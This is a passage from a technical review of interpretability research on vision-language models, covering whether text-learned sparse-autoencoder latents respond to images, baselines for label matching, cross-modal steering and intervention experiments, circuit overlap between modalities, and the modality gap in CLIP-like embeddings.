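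Comparing pictures that differ mainly in the subject is more informative. When Goh and colleagues tested a neuron for Donald Trump, they searched for photographs of 11 people "giving a speech at a microphone" and removed those without a clear view of the face. Since every photograph showed a similar scene, microphones and stages could not explain why the neuron responded most to Trump. A similar test for a Golden Gate Bridge latent would compare photographs of the bridge with photographs of other red suspension bridges over water, taken from similar distances.

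The neuron also responded, more weakly, to people who had worked closely with Trump, such as Mike Pence. Similarly, a neuron for Barack Obama responded weakly to pictures of Michelle Obama, and one for morning responded weakly to pictures of breakfast. Goh and colleagues therefore compare these neurons to the topic features of language models, and warn that calling them "concept neurons" might encourage people to overinterpret them.

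Researchers should test a latent on things associated with its labeled concept, in both text and images, before they treat a response to an image as an error. Suppose a bridge latent is active on a picture of fog over San Francisco Bay in which no bridge is visible. If it is also active on text about the fog that doesn't mention the bridge, it may stand for something broader, such as San Francisco scenery. In that case, the response shared by text and images is real, and the label is too narrow. If the latent is inactive on such text, the response to the picture needs another explanation.

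### Rare subjects and selected examples

A latent can look much more selective than it is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs show a bridge. The latent is active on 90 of these and on 2% of the other 9,900, which is 198 photographs. Only 31% of the 288 photographs that activate it show a bridge. But if it is usually more active on bridges than on anything else, the 20 photographs that activate it most may all show bridges.

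The latent does carry information about bridges, since a photograph of a bridge is 45 times as likely to activate it as another photograph is. Only 31% of its activations in the larger collection are on bridges because other photographs are so much more common there. In a test with 100 bridges and 100 other pictures, the same latent would be active on 90 bridges and about 2 others, so 98% of its activations would be on bridges. Both percentages are hard to interpret without knowing the share of bridges in the test. The latent could be active on only 10 of the 9,900 other photographs, or about 0.1%, for 90% of its activations in the larger collection to be on bridges.

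The 5% filter that Venhoff and colleagues used would not remove this latent, because it is active on only 2.9% of images. A higher activation threshold might help, but researchers who use one should also report how many bridges it removes.

Labels have a similar problem on text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) scored descriptions of latents on a mixture of the strongest examples and random pieces of text, and then on random pieces alone. The scores were significantly lower on random text alone, although the latents still did better than the alternatives the paper compared them with. Random sampling also has a weakness, because a latent for something rare will be inactive on nearly every example.

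Goh and colleagues dealt with this by dividing a neuron's range of activations into equal intervals and sampling a fixed number of images from each. A person then sorted the images into categories without seeing the activations. For the Trump neuron they labelled about 650 images, and more than 90% of those with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. For a neuron that responded to a region of Africa, the strongest activations were mostly on flags, country names and other national symbols, but the medium activations, which were much more common, seemed to be mostly about ethnicity. A label based only on the top images would not have described most of that neuron's activity.

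This kind of sampling measures specificity but not sensitivity, because pictures of the subject that barely activate the neuron are mixed in with a vast number of unrelated images that also have activations near zero. To measure sensitivity, researchers must first collect pictures of the subject without regard to the neuron, as Goh and colleagues did with the photographs of speeches. Templeton and colleagues point out that it is hard to generate text examples of a concept without bias. Images may be easier, because collections such as COCO already have labels for the objects in them. But these collections are biased towards everyday objects in plain view, and image searches tend to return typical pictures.

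### How often a label fits by chance

In another invented example, a judge decides that a random label fits a random image 10% of the time. Like Venhoff and colleagues, a researcher takes the three strongest latents for each image and counts a match if at least one label fits. If the labels fit independently of one another, the chance that none fits is 0.9³, or about 73%, so at least one fits 27% of the time even if the latents have nothing to do with the image. With a more lenient judge, who accepts a random label 20% of the time, chance alone produces a match 49% of the time. A reported matching rate of 50% would therefore be well above chance with the first judge but barely above it with the second.

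In practice the labels are not independent. Latents that are active together often have related labels, which tend to fit or fail together, and this lowers the chance of at least one match. Broad labels raise that chance, because a label such as "outdoor activities" fits many more images than "suspension bridges". Researchers therefore need to measure the baseline, which they can do by keeping each image's three labels together, pairing them with a different image, and asking the same judge the same question. The shuffled pairs have the same mixture of broad and narrow labels as the real ones, so any difference in the matching rate must come from the pairing.

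Researchers already use baselines of this kind for text. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) shuffles descriptions between latents when it tests whether the descriptions predict a latent's effect on the output. It also builds a dictionary from 131,072 random directions, with 50 active at a time. Applying such a dictionary to image tokens would show how many matches the procedure finds with random latents.

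A random shuffle can still be too easy a test. Suppose a latent labelled "bridge" really responds to rivers. Its label will still fit its own images more often than random ones, many of which show kitchens or cats. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (Weng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter control for comparisons between image and text representations, which gives every image the caption of a different but similar image. Two people judged a sample of the new captions, and both called an estimated 61% of them wrong.

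One of the measures they tested, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two models represent the similarities among all the items in a collection. CKA was 0.66 when every caption was replaced by a similar one, but only 0.46 when 80% of images kept their own captions and the rest received random ones. A high value therefore did not mean that images were matched with the right captions. On the pairs that both people had called wrong, the median overlap across 22 models between the 50 nearest neighbours in images and in text fell only from 0.256 to 0.197. The share of images for which a model ranked the assigned caption first fell from 56.0% to 2.5%. Neighbour overlap mostly reflects the general kind of scene, while ranking the assigned caption first depends on details that distinguish one scene from another.

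Researchers could test a bridge latent in the same way, by pairing each photograph of a bridge with a similar one that has no bridge, such as a river between similar hills. If the judge accepts the label almost as often for the pictures without bridges, or if the latent is almost as active on them, the evidence supports only the claim that the latent responds to that type of scene.

Researchers should also check how often the judge accepts wrong labels and how often it rejects right ones. Weng and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, as well as people, decide which substituted captions were wrong. Of the captions the model marked as wrong, 87% were wrong according to their reference labels, below their target of 90%. It also rejected 11% of the original captions, above their limit of 5%. Some of these may have been bad captions, since both people rejected 3 of the 50 original pairs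 they were shown. Weng and colleagues based their claim on the human judgements instead. This judge was too strict, but a judge of labels could equally be too lenient. Krojer and colleagues used the same judge prompt for all three of their methods for reading image tokens. That makes the comparison fairer, but a lenient judge could still have inflated all three percentages.

Even a latent with an accurate label may not reflect anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained dictionaries on language models with random weights. In many settings, automatic scores for the latents' descriptions were similar to those for trained models. This may be because random layers still preserve a good deal of information about which word is at each position, so a latent can respond consistently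 to one word and receive a sensible label. In *SAEBench* (2025), latents from a trained model had only slightly higher automatic description scores than those from a random one, but did far better on most tests that used known labels, such as predicting a property of a text from a few latents. This is a reason to prefer testing image latents against annotated objects over relying on a judge's opinion that a description fits.

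### Changing one part of a drawing

The controls so far compare many images, but one can also change a single part of one input and check whether the latent's activation changes as the label predicts. *Visual Features Across Modalities* (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, 2025) does this with the ASCII and SVG drawings from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. The experiments involve no image tokens, but they are a good example of how to test a latent.

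The researchers began with smiley faces and removed every comment or description from the code, so the model could not have relied on the word "eye". In Claude Haiku 3.5, a latent that responds to prose about eyes in several languages was also active on the eyes of the faces. The researchers then looked for the least context it needed. An "@" on its own did not activate it, but in the ASCII face, the top of the head, made of an underscore and slashes, was enough to make it active on the two "@" characters that followed. In the SVG face, the eyes had to follow a circle for the face. When the researchers moved the eyes before all of this context, the latent was no longer active on them, even though the rest of the face was still there.

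These results rule out the idea that the latent responds to "@" or to small circles wherever they occur. They also show that order matters, because when an eye comes before the face, the model has no context yet to identify the circle as an eye. In a dog drawn by a person, no nose latent was active at first, because the code for the nose came before the code for the eyes. One became active once the researchers moved the nose after the eyes. Without this second test, they could have concluded that the model did not recognise the nose. The problem is less likely with photographs, because an encoder such as CLIP's processes all the patches of an image together.

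Other changes produced false responses. In Claude's drawing of a dog, a latent for mouths and lips in a Sonnet 4.5 base model was most active on part of the muzzle. When the researchers moved the curves for the mouth and tail away from the eyes, the latent became most active on the collar, a red rounded rectangle, and stayed active through the code for the bell. The ears and nose also partly activated the latent for eyes.

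The label "mouth" may be slightly wrong, and the latent may respond to the collar because it responds to any mouth-like shape that follows a pair of eyes. Or the label may be right and the model may have misidentified the collar as a mouth, as a person might when looking at a few lines of the code. In that case, the response wouldn't count against the label. Asking the model which part of the drawing is the mouth would help to separate these explanations. The same question arises when a bridge latent responds to a photograph of a pier.

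Tarng and colleagues also tested whether latents can change what the model draws. They gave the Sonnet 4.5 base model the code for a yellow smiley face and asked for a simple drawing in a similar style. Without steering, the model drew nearly the same face. They then steered with latents they had found by checking which ones activated on ordinary sentences. Steering negatively with a latent called "say smile" produced a frowning face, and at about half the strength it produced a straight mouth. The same latent turned the ASCII smile into a frown. Steering positively with "say cat" added ears, whiskers and a muzzle.

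This is stronger evidence than a shared activation, because a latent found in prose changed the shape of a drawing in the expected direction. The change was also gradual, from smile to straight line to frown, so general damage to the output is an unlikely explanation. But "say smile" is what the researchers call a motor feature, which makes particular words more likely and is active just before them. Such latents worked better for steering than those that respond to a concept in the input. The frown therefore does not show that the model uses its latents for eyes or mouths to recognise a face.

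Anthropic asks readers to treat the work like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting. It reports only a few examples and no rates. It describes the eye latent in Haiku as sensitive to the colour of the circles, but also describes the latents as resilient to changes in colour, without measuring the size of either effect. To turn these examples into a test, researchers would have to choose the changes in advance, apply them to many drawings, and count how often the activation changed as predicted.

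## Intervening across modalities

A latent can pass every control showing that it responds to cats in text and photographs, yet not help the model name the cat. The residual stream at an image token may contain much that later layers never use. A cat latent learned from text might be active on a photograph because its encoder vector overlaps with directions for fur or pets, and the model might recognise the cat from those directions instead. Templeton and colleagues found that, even on text, activation was a poor guide to a latent's effect. To show that a model uses a text-learned feature on a picture, a researcher has to change that feature while the model processes the picture and compare the model's answers with and without the change. Schwettmann and colleagues removed neurons while GPT-J processed images, but they had chosen those neurons for their influence on a noun in the caption,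 not for their response to text.

### Three changes to one picture

Suppose a model receives a photograph of a cat on a sofa with the question "What animal is this?", and answers "cat". A dictionary trained on text has a cat latent and a dog latent, with decoder directions d_cat and d_dog. At an image token v that covers the cat, their activations are f_cat(v) and f_dog(v). The researcher can change v in three ways:

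removal: v′ = v − f_cat(v) d_cat

addition: v′ = v + α d_dog

replacement: v′ = v + (t_cat − f_cat(v)) d_cat + (t_dog − f_dog(v)) d_dog

The researcher chooses the strength α. The values t_cat and t_dog come from a matching text run, in which the model answers the same question about a written description of a dog on a sofa. If the cat latent's activation is 6 on the photograph and 0 in the text run, and the dog latent's is 1 on the photograph and 8 in the text run, replacement subtracts 6d_cat and adds 7d_dog. Replacement has an advantage over addition because its strength comes from the model's normal range on text. Kravets and colleagues used a fixed strength of 10 for VISTA's object edits.

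| Change | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Remove "cat" | The model stops mentioning a cat but still describes the sofa | The answer depended on this direction |
| Remove "cat" | The model still answers "cat" | The model does not need this direction, or other latents, tokens or layers supply the same information |
| Add "dog" | The model answers "dog" | Later layers respond to the text direction at image tokens, but a photograph of a dog may not produce it |
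| Add "dog" | The model still answers "cat" | Later layers ignore the direction at image tokens, or the change is too weak or too late |
| Replace with text values | The model answers "dog" | The text values have a similar effect at image tokens, at a strength that occurs naturally |
| Any of these | Random directions of equal size have the same effect | The size of the disturbance is enough to explain the result |

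When removing the cat latent doesn't change the model's answers about a photograph of a cat, the researcher needs to run the same test on text. If the answers about a written cat don't change either, the latent is a poor one, and the null result on the photograph isn't evidence of a difference between modalities. Attention may also have copied information about the cat to the question tokens before the layer where the researcher changes the image tokens, so the test has to cover several layers.

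The comparison with random directions matters most for removal, but it is also necessary for addition, because "dog" may be the model's second choice for this photograph, in which case anything that weakens "cat" will produce it. Suppose adding d_dog raises the probability of "dog" from 5% to 60%. If 20 random directions of the same length leave it between 4% and 9%, the effect is specific to the dog direction. If they raise it to between 45% and 65%, there is no evidence of a specific effect. As a further check, adding the direction for a less likely animal, such as a rabbit, should produce "rabbit" and not "dog".

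Even a specific effect may occur only because d_dog makes the word "dog" more likely, as some latents do, and not because it gives the model information about the animal. To distinguish these, the researcher could ask the model whether people usually take this animal for walks on a lead. If adding d_dog changes the answer from "no" to "yes", the later layers have used it as information about the animal.

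### Applying a task from text to a picture

The best-developed replacement experiments concern tasks. When a language model receives examples such as "Greece: Athens", the vector at the separator before the next answer comes to represent the task the examples share, here naming capitals. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, took this "task vector" from a prompt with five text examples. They then gave the model a picture with no instructions and replaced the vector at the matching layer and separator with the one from the text prompt.

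They used six tasks, such as naming a country's capital or currency, an animal's Latin name or a food's colour. They chose the layer on 30 validation items per task and tested on 100 others. These are the average accuracies:

| Model | Text examples in the prompt | Vector from text examples | Image examples in the prompt | Vector from image examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18% | 32% | – | – |
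| Mantis-Fuyu | 9% | 31% | 18% | 20% |
| Idefics2 | 18% | 51% | 43% | 31% |

Always giving the most common answer from the examples would score 14%, and the models scored 0% or 1% with no information about the task. A single vector from text worked better than the full text examples. When given the full examples, the models often just described the picture. In LLaVA-1.5, however, the vector did no better than always giving the most common answer when naming young animals (18%) or flavours (31%).

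The capital and currency tasks need different answers about countries, so the vector must have done more than make the models talk about countries. With it, Idefics2 reached 61% on capitals and 40% on currencies. When Luo and colleagues projected the vectors onto the vocabulary, the top word at a middle layer of Idefics2 was "headquarters" for capitals and "currency" for currencies, whether the examples were text or images. The vectors for the examples still clustered by modality at a middle layer.

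LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2 started from the text-only language models Vicuna and Mistral, respectively. Task vectors from those original models worked at least as well on pictures as vectors from the vision-language models themselves, with accuracies of 37% in LLaVA-1.5 and 52% in Idefics2. This is good evidence that the task representations came from text and survived training on images.

The experiment is less direct evidence about objects. Luo and colleagues replaced the vector at a word token after the picture and left the image tokens alone, so the model still had to recognise Greece from the picture. For a text-learned task to produce "Athens", information about the country had to reach the later layers in a form the task could use. That suggests pictures and names lead to similar representations by then, but the similarity might exist only near the end of the network. The experiment also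 can't identify which directions mattered, because it replaced the entire vector.

### Steering image tokens with directions from text

In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) changed the image tokens in three multimodal models. They took all their steering vectors from the text-only language models on which the multimodal models were built.

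Their simplest experiment closely resembles adding "dog" to a cat. They showed PaliGemma 2 (10 billion parameters) a plain yellow-orange image and added the direction of a "red" latent to its image tokens at layer 20. As they increased the strength, "orange" became the most likely colour, peaking at a strength of 50, and "red" became the most likely beyond 75. If the direction only promoted the word "red", "orange" would be less likely to come first, although words for similar colours may also have similar vectors.

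They then tried to make the models better at counting and at judging spatial relations. For each concept they averaged the directions of relevant latents, trained a linear classifier (a probe), or calculated a mean shift:

m = (average vector at words expressing the concept) − (average vector at other words in the same sentences)

They chose the layer and strength on at least 500 questions from CV-Bench, a test of visual understanding, and measured accuracy on 150 others per task. These are the results when they changed only the image tokens:

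| Model | Task | No steering | Latents | Probe | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2, 3B | Spatial relations | 76.0% | 78.7% | 76.7% | 78.7% |
| PaliGemma 2, 3B | Counting | 59.3% | 62.0% | 60.7% | 62.0% |
| PaliGemma 2, 10B | Spatial relations | 79.3% | 79.3% | 79.3% | 78.7% |
| PaliGemma 2, 10B | Counting | 63.3% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 64.7% |
| Idefics3, 8B | Spatial relations | 73.3% | 78.0% | 72.7% | 76.7% |
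| Idefics3, 8B | Counting | 59.3% | 60.0% | 59.3% | 60.7% |

One question accounts for about 0.7 percentage points, so all but two of these changes amount to four questions or fewer. Steering the word tokens worked better for spatial relations, raising the smaller PaliGemma 2 from 76.0% to 83.3% with mean shift. Gan and colleagues also found large gains on some other tests, including a rise from 59.8% to 94.0% for Idefics3 when counting objects in computer-generated scenes. But they chose separately for each of those tests whether to steer image tokens, word tokens or both, so the gains don't isolate the effect of steering image tokens.

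Better accuracy is also a less specific outcome than a changed colour. A vector for counting might help by making the model treat the question as one about numbers, whatever the image tokens represent. Vectors for "attribute" and "entity" improved spatial judgements too, which could mean that recognising objects helps the model locate them, or that the vectors are not very specific. The reported comparison is with prompting, which usually did worse. Random vectors tuned with the same search over layers and strengths would be a more relevant control.

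*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) added emotion vectors derived from text to the image tokens of Qwen3-VL, without adapting them to images. On two collections of face photographs, the log-probability of the matching emotion rose by 6.07 and 4.77. If these are natural logarithms, its probability increased roughly 430-fold and 120-fold, although a tiny starting probability can make such ratios large. The effects were close to those of vectors derived from photographs, and the pattern was similar in two other models.

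Yet the text vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the vectors derived from photographs. That is far higher than two random vectors would have in thousands of dimensions, but the text and photograph vectors still point mostly in different directions. Adding a text vector can therefore control a model's answer about a face even when faces mainly produce a different vector. This is the main weakness of addition as evidence for a shared representation, so removal and replacement are needed as well.

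In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), vectors transferred from one modality to the other needed larger strengths than vectors used within one, possibly because only part of each vector lies along directions that matter in the new modality. *Through the LENS* (2026) found a smaller difference. At layer 8 of LLaVA, steering image tokens towards the centre of a cluster of mostly text tokens worked nearly as well as using a cluster of mostly image tokens.

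### Changing what the image encoder provides

Researchers can also intervene before the image reaches the language model. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained a dictionary on the activations of CLIP's image encoder for ImageNet photographs. They inserted it between the encoder and the adapter of LLaVA-1.5, set one latent to a fixed value at every image token, and passed the reconstructed vectors to the adapter, leaving the language model unchanged.

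In one example, LLaVA received a white image and a request for a short love poem. As the activation of a latent that responds to pictures of pencils increased, the poem first mentioned features of pencils and then became about pencils. Lowering the activation of a latent for knives made LLaVA first describe the knives in a photograph as wooden utensils and then omit them, while it still mentioned the strawberries and the cutting board.

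A larger test used 100 latents, and GPT-4.1-mini judged the outputs. The alternative method, difference in means, uses the same idea as mean shift.

| Outcome | Latent | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted concept appears | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Concept appears and the model follows the prompt | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| Suppressed concept disappears | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Concept disappears and the model still describes unrelated images correctly | 52.5% | 33.3% |

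The latents' main advantage was that they did less damage to descriptions of unrelated images, which kept the right content 81.4% of the time, compared with 38.7% for the other method. Both methods made the targeted content disappear equally often, so counting only disappearances would have shown no difference between them.

In another check, Pach and colleagues asked LLaVA to name in one word what a white image showed, then used CLIP to compare that word with the 16 pictures that most activated the latent. Setting the latent to 100 raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. Correct pairs of pictures and class names score 0.283 and random pairs 0.185, so steering closed about two-thirds of the gap between the unsteered score and the score for correct pairs. They also report that some latents have no clear effect and others have broader effects than their pictures suggest. Steering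 a golden retriever latent, for example, can produce text about any dog.

The experiment shows that a single direction in the encoder can determine which words the language model writes. It doesn't test text-learned features, because these latents were learned from images. In a stronger test, a researcher could raise CLIP's pencil latent and check whether a text-learned pencil latent inside the language model also becomes active. If setting the text-learned latent to zero stopped LLaVA from writing about pencils, the CLIP latent's effect would have to pass through it.

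### Do the same components do the work?

A model might use the same direction for written and pictured cats but compute it with different attention heads and neurons. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) looked for the components that matter in each modality. They use "circuit" to mean a small set of attention heads and individual neurons at particular positions that is enough to do a task. Each of their five tasks had a text version and an image version. In the counting task, for example, the model received either a list of objects or a picture of them, followed by the same question.

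To test a circuit, they replaced the activations of every component outside it with activations from a prompt with a different answer. Let D be the model's preference for the right answer over that other answer. Then

faithfulness = (D with only the circuit intact − D with nothing intact) / (D of the full model − D with nothing intact)

The researchers used the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%, which on average contained 7% of the components for text and 15% for images. They measured the overlap between the text and image circuits within each of Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, correcting for chance. They also swapped parts of the text and image circuits and measured faithfulness again.

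| Part of the prompt | Overlap above chance | Effect of exchanging the components |
|---|---|---|
| The picture, or the text that replaces it | About 0% | Faithfulness falls to the level of random components |
| The question | 12% | Little |
| The last token, where the model starts its answer | 38% | Little |

The two circuits share few components for processing the question, which is surprising because the question has the same words in both versions. But each circuit's question components also work in the other modality, so the low overlap doesn't mean that the two modalities need different computations at that stage. The model seems to have several components that can perform the same function, and the selection method picked different ones. By contrast, the components that process the picture can't replace those that process the text, even in Gemma 3, whose language model was trained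 on images from the start.

Pictures and text could still share a feature even though the model processes them through different circuits, because different neurons can add the same direction to the residual stream. A claim about a shared concept is usually about the resulting representation rather than the circuit that produces it.

Nikankin and colleagues found that image tokens become more similar to the matching text in later layers, which is consistent with the late alignment that Venhoff and colleagues measured. By then, attention has already carried information from the picture to later tokens. They therefore moved the image tokens' vectors from late layers back into early ones and ran the model again. Accuracy on image tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the gap between the image and text versions of the tasks. The extra processing alone could have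 caused this gain, so they did the same with the text versions, where the gain was smaller in about 79% of cases. That supports the explanation that late alignment contributes to the gap, but factual recall about pictured people and landmarks improved by only 0.3 to 2.4 points, so late alignment is probably not the main problem there.

### Tracing one picture through a model

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, followed individual features through Gemma-3-4B. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a feed-forward network's output from its input. Once a transcoder has replaced each such network, and attention patterns and other nonlinear steps are fixed at their values for one prompt, the effect of one latent on another is

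effect = (activation of the first latent) × (weight connecting it to the second)

Adding up these effects gives a graph from the image tokens to the answer. People then examined the latents and grouped those with similar functions.

In one experiment, the model was given a picture of Mars and completed "This is the planet". The researchers suppressed middle-layer latents for the appearance of Mars and activated latents found with a picture of Earth. Later latents and the answer both changed to Earth. The values used in this replacement came from another picture, so the experiment would have tested intervention across modalities only if the latents and values had come from a text about Earth.

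Yang and colleagues found that latents combining a thing's appearance with its meaning mostly emerged around layer 20 of 34, while latents in earlier layers mostly responded to one modality. A picture of a sea otter activated a latent for sea lions, which look similar. The picture also activated a latent for pictures of animals with "sea" in their names, including sea urchins and sea slugs, so that latent's grouping seems to come from language.

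Yang and colleagues trained the transcoders on both text and images, so none of these latents was learned from text alone, unlike those of a text-only dictionary. They studied one model, labelled the circuits by hand, and judged the interventions by inspecting the outputs of a version with transcoders in place of its feed-forward networks. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also used transcoders and traced nouns and adjectives in captions to small regions of the image. Researchers still disagree about the depth at which the modalities meet. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) argues for alignment from the first layer in the same model, but it used synthesised images, and its results may not hold for ordinary photographs.

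### Will a detector trained on text work on images?

Templeton and colleagues saw image responses as an encouraging sign that interpretability methods can work on unfamiliar inputs. If they can, a developer might be able to train a detector for violence, for example, on labelled text and use it unchanged on photographs. The successful steering experiments make this more plausible, but steering depends on later layers responding to a direction, whereas a detector needs images to produce that direction.

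An emotion vector derived from text could be much worse at detecting an emotion in images than one derived from photographs, but change the model's answer just as strongly when added. Suppose an angry face moves the image vectors 8 units along the photograph direction, and other differences between images have a standard deviation of 2 along any direction. A detector using the photograph direction then separates angry faces from others by 4 standard deviations, which gives about 98% accuracy on a balanced test. If the text direction has a cosine similarity of 0.25 with the photograph direction, it picks up only 2 of the 8 units, or 1 standard deviation, and its accuracy is at best about 69%.

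Another problem is the detector's threshold. A linear detector calculates w · x + b and reports the concept when the result is positive. If image tokens differ from text tokens on average, their scores all shift by

w · (average image vector − average text vector)

Suppose a detector has a threshold of 0, and its scores on text average 1.5 with the concept and −1.5 without it. If images shift every score by −2, the averages become −0.5 and −3.5, and the detector misses most pictures of the concept even though it still ranks them above the others. If the shift is +2, it wrongly detects the concept in most of the other pictures.

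Some shift between modalities is likely. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe could perfectly distinguish image tokens from caption tokens at the input to the language model, for every model and dataset tested. The average cosine similarity was 0.21 between tokens of the same modality and 0.02 between tokens of different modalities. This difference may not harm a particular detector, since it could be at right angles to w, and it may shrink in later layers. Subtracting the average vector of some unlabelled images would correct a constant shift but wouldn't restore a signal that points in another direction.

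The image tokens may also lack the information that a text-trained detector needs. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) trained probes on Qwen2.5-VL to predict how concrete a word is and how easily it brings an image to mind. Probes on image tokens did consistently badly, and probes on word tokens did worse when the model also received a real picture. The image-token probes were trained directly on image tokens, so poor transfer from text doesn't explain their results. A detector trained on text is unlikely to succeed where they failed.

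The matching rates for text-learned latents come closest to a measured success, but they don't show how often a detector for a chosen concept misses it or raises a false alarm. Direct measurements of these errors seem to be rare. A direct test would fix the detector and its threshold on text, run it on labelled images, and report the rates of misses and false alarms for both text and images. It would also report how well the detector's scores rank the images, to distinguish a bad threshold from a missing signal, and compare the results with those of a detector trained on images, to estimate how detectable the concept is in them.

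## When image and text use different directions for the same concept

The emotion vectors derived from text changed Qwen3-VL's answers about faces, even though photographs of faces mostly produced different directions. Two directions can overlap without being the same, so a latent learned from text can still be active on a picture. When such a latent responds to an image, the model may therefore be using the same direction for the written and pictured concept, or two directions that only overlap.

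| Relation | Meaning | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| One latent | The same unit of a dictionary is active on images of a thing and on text about it | Compare the latent's activations on images and text |
| One direction | The thing moves the model's vector the same way in both modalities | Estimate a direction separately from images and from text, and compare the two |
| Two directions active together | Each modality has its own direction, and both are present in matching pairs | Correlate an image latent with a text latent over images and their captions |

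The directions are part of the model, whereas the latents also depend on how researchers trained the dictionary. A single latent can respond to two different directions, and a dictionary can obscure that a model uses one direction for both modalities.

### The modality gap

Most research on these relations concerns models like CLIP, which turn a whole image or caption into one vector, called an embedding, in a shared space. Training makes each image similar to its own caption, but images and captions still occupy separate regions, a separation called the modality gap. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2 in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*. In all four models, two images or two captions were on average more similar to each other than an image and a caption were.

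An invented example with three dimensions shows how such a gap can exist even when every concept has one direction:

| Input | Baseball | Beach | Modality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of baseball | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Caption about baseball | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Photograph of a beach | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Caption about a beach | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The photograph of baseball has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the photograph of the beach, 0 with its own caption and −0.5 with the caption about the beach. It is closer to an unrelated photograph than to its own caption. But it is still closer to the right caption than to the wrong one, which is what CLIP's training rewards, so there is little training pressure to remove the gap between images and captions. In this example, "baseball" adds the same vector to images and captions, and the whole gap comes from a constant difference between the modalities. Researchers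 have to look at individual features to find out whether concepts also have different directions in images and text.

### Mostly one modality per latent

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained dictionaries on 600,000 embeddings of images and captions from COCO. For each latent they calculated

modality score = (average activation on images) / (average activation on images + average activation on text)

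A score of 1 means a latent is active only on images, 0 means only on text, and 0.5 means equally on both. In all four models, the scores clustered near 0 and 1, with a smaller group around 0.5. When the researchers weighted latents by their average activation, single-modality latents had nearly all of the weight. A concept therefore often has one latent for images and another for text, which is known as the modality split.

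To test whether these latents simply detect if the input is an image or a text, Papadimitriou and colleagues used each latent's direction to sort embeddings into images and captions. Many directions did little better than chance, so those latents cannot mainly represent modality. But the directions of the latents with the highest average activation often sorted very well, so some of the most used latents may largely represent modality.

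A latent can respond to only one modality even though its direction encodes little about modality, because the dictionary keeps only the strongest latents for each input. Suppose a surfing latent scores 0.50 on photographs of surfing and 0.40 on captions about it, and the dictionary keeps only scores above 0.45. The latent is then active only on photographs and has a modality score of 1. The surfing direction is also present in the captions, but the dictionary drops the latent there because other latents score higher. Checking the scores before selection would reveal such cases.

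To find latents that link the modalities, Papadimitriou and colleagues defined a bridge score for every pair of latents i and j:

bridge score = (average of i's activation on an image × j's activation on its caption) × (cosine similarity of their directions)

An image latent for surfboards has high bridge scores with a group of text latents for related descriptions. A text latent for "banana" connects to several image latents, which respond to bananas on a table, in someone's hand or cut into pieces. These links suggest that the model relates images to text partly through groups of latents. However, the score uses the average product of two activations without correcting for how often each latent is active, so two latents that are each active on many inputs can score highly by coincidence.

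### Why reconstruction splits a concept

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, a workshop paper, propose that the split occurs because the directions really do differ. They write an image embedding x and the embedding y of its caption as

x = z₁φ₁ + z₂φ₂ + … + zₙφₙ

y = z₁ψ₁ + z₂ψ₂ + … + zₙψₙ

The image and the caption have the same code, which consists of the strengths zᵢ. Concept i has the direction φᵢ in images and ψᵢ in text, both of length 1. Lee and colleagues call a difference between φᵢ and ψᵢ cross-modal feature heterogeneity.

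Suppose a dictionary has to reconstruct both kinds of embedding, and each concept is very rarely present. Nearly every embedding that contains any concept then contains only one, so the average error depends mainly on how well the dictionary reconstructs each of the 2n directions on its own. With at least 2n latents, the dictionary can give each direction its own latent and reconstruct it perfectly. A latent shared by φᵢ and ψᵢ can't reconstruct both perfectly unless they are the same, and sharing does not otherwise reduce the reconstruction loss. Splitting every concept whose two directions differ therefore minimises the loss, to leading order.

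The proof depends on simplifications, including a dictionary that has no bias and keeps only its strongest latent. Real embeddings contain many concepts at once, and a caption seldom mentions everything in a photograph, so the codes for an image and its caption are never quite the same. Training also doesn't always find the best solution. Lee and colleagues tested this with artificial embeddings built from 3,072 directions. There were 1,024 shared concepts, each with an image direction and a text direction, plus 512 concepts found only in images and 512 found only in text. A dictionary with 8,192 latents had more than enough room for every direction, but it still tended to merge a concept's image and text directions when they were close. When the two directions were identical, one shared dictionary worked better than separate ones.

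For evidence from real models, the researchers trained separate dictionaries on COCO images and captions, using embeddings from CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP 2. They treated an image latent and a text latent as likely partners if their activations correlated strongly over matching image-caption pairs, then measured the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the two latents' directions. More strongly correlated latents tended to be closer, but the distances did not cluster near zero even when the correlation was at least 0.8. Larger versions of the four models showed the same pattern.

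Some of this distance could come from the dictionaries rather than the models, because two dictionaries trained on the same data can disagree. Lee and colleagues do not report the distance between matched latents from two image dictionaries trained with different random seeds. That distance would show how much disagreement to expect. Correlation is also an imperfect sign of shared meaning. An image latent for baseball fields and a text latent for baseball players would often be active together, but we would expect their directions to differ because they represent different concepts.

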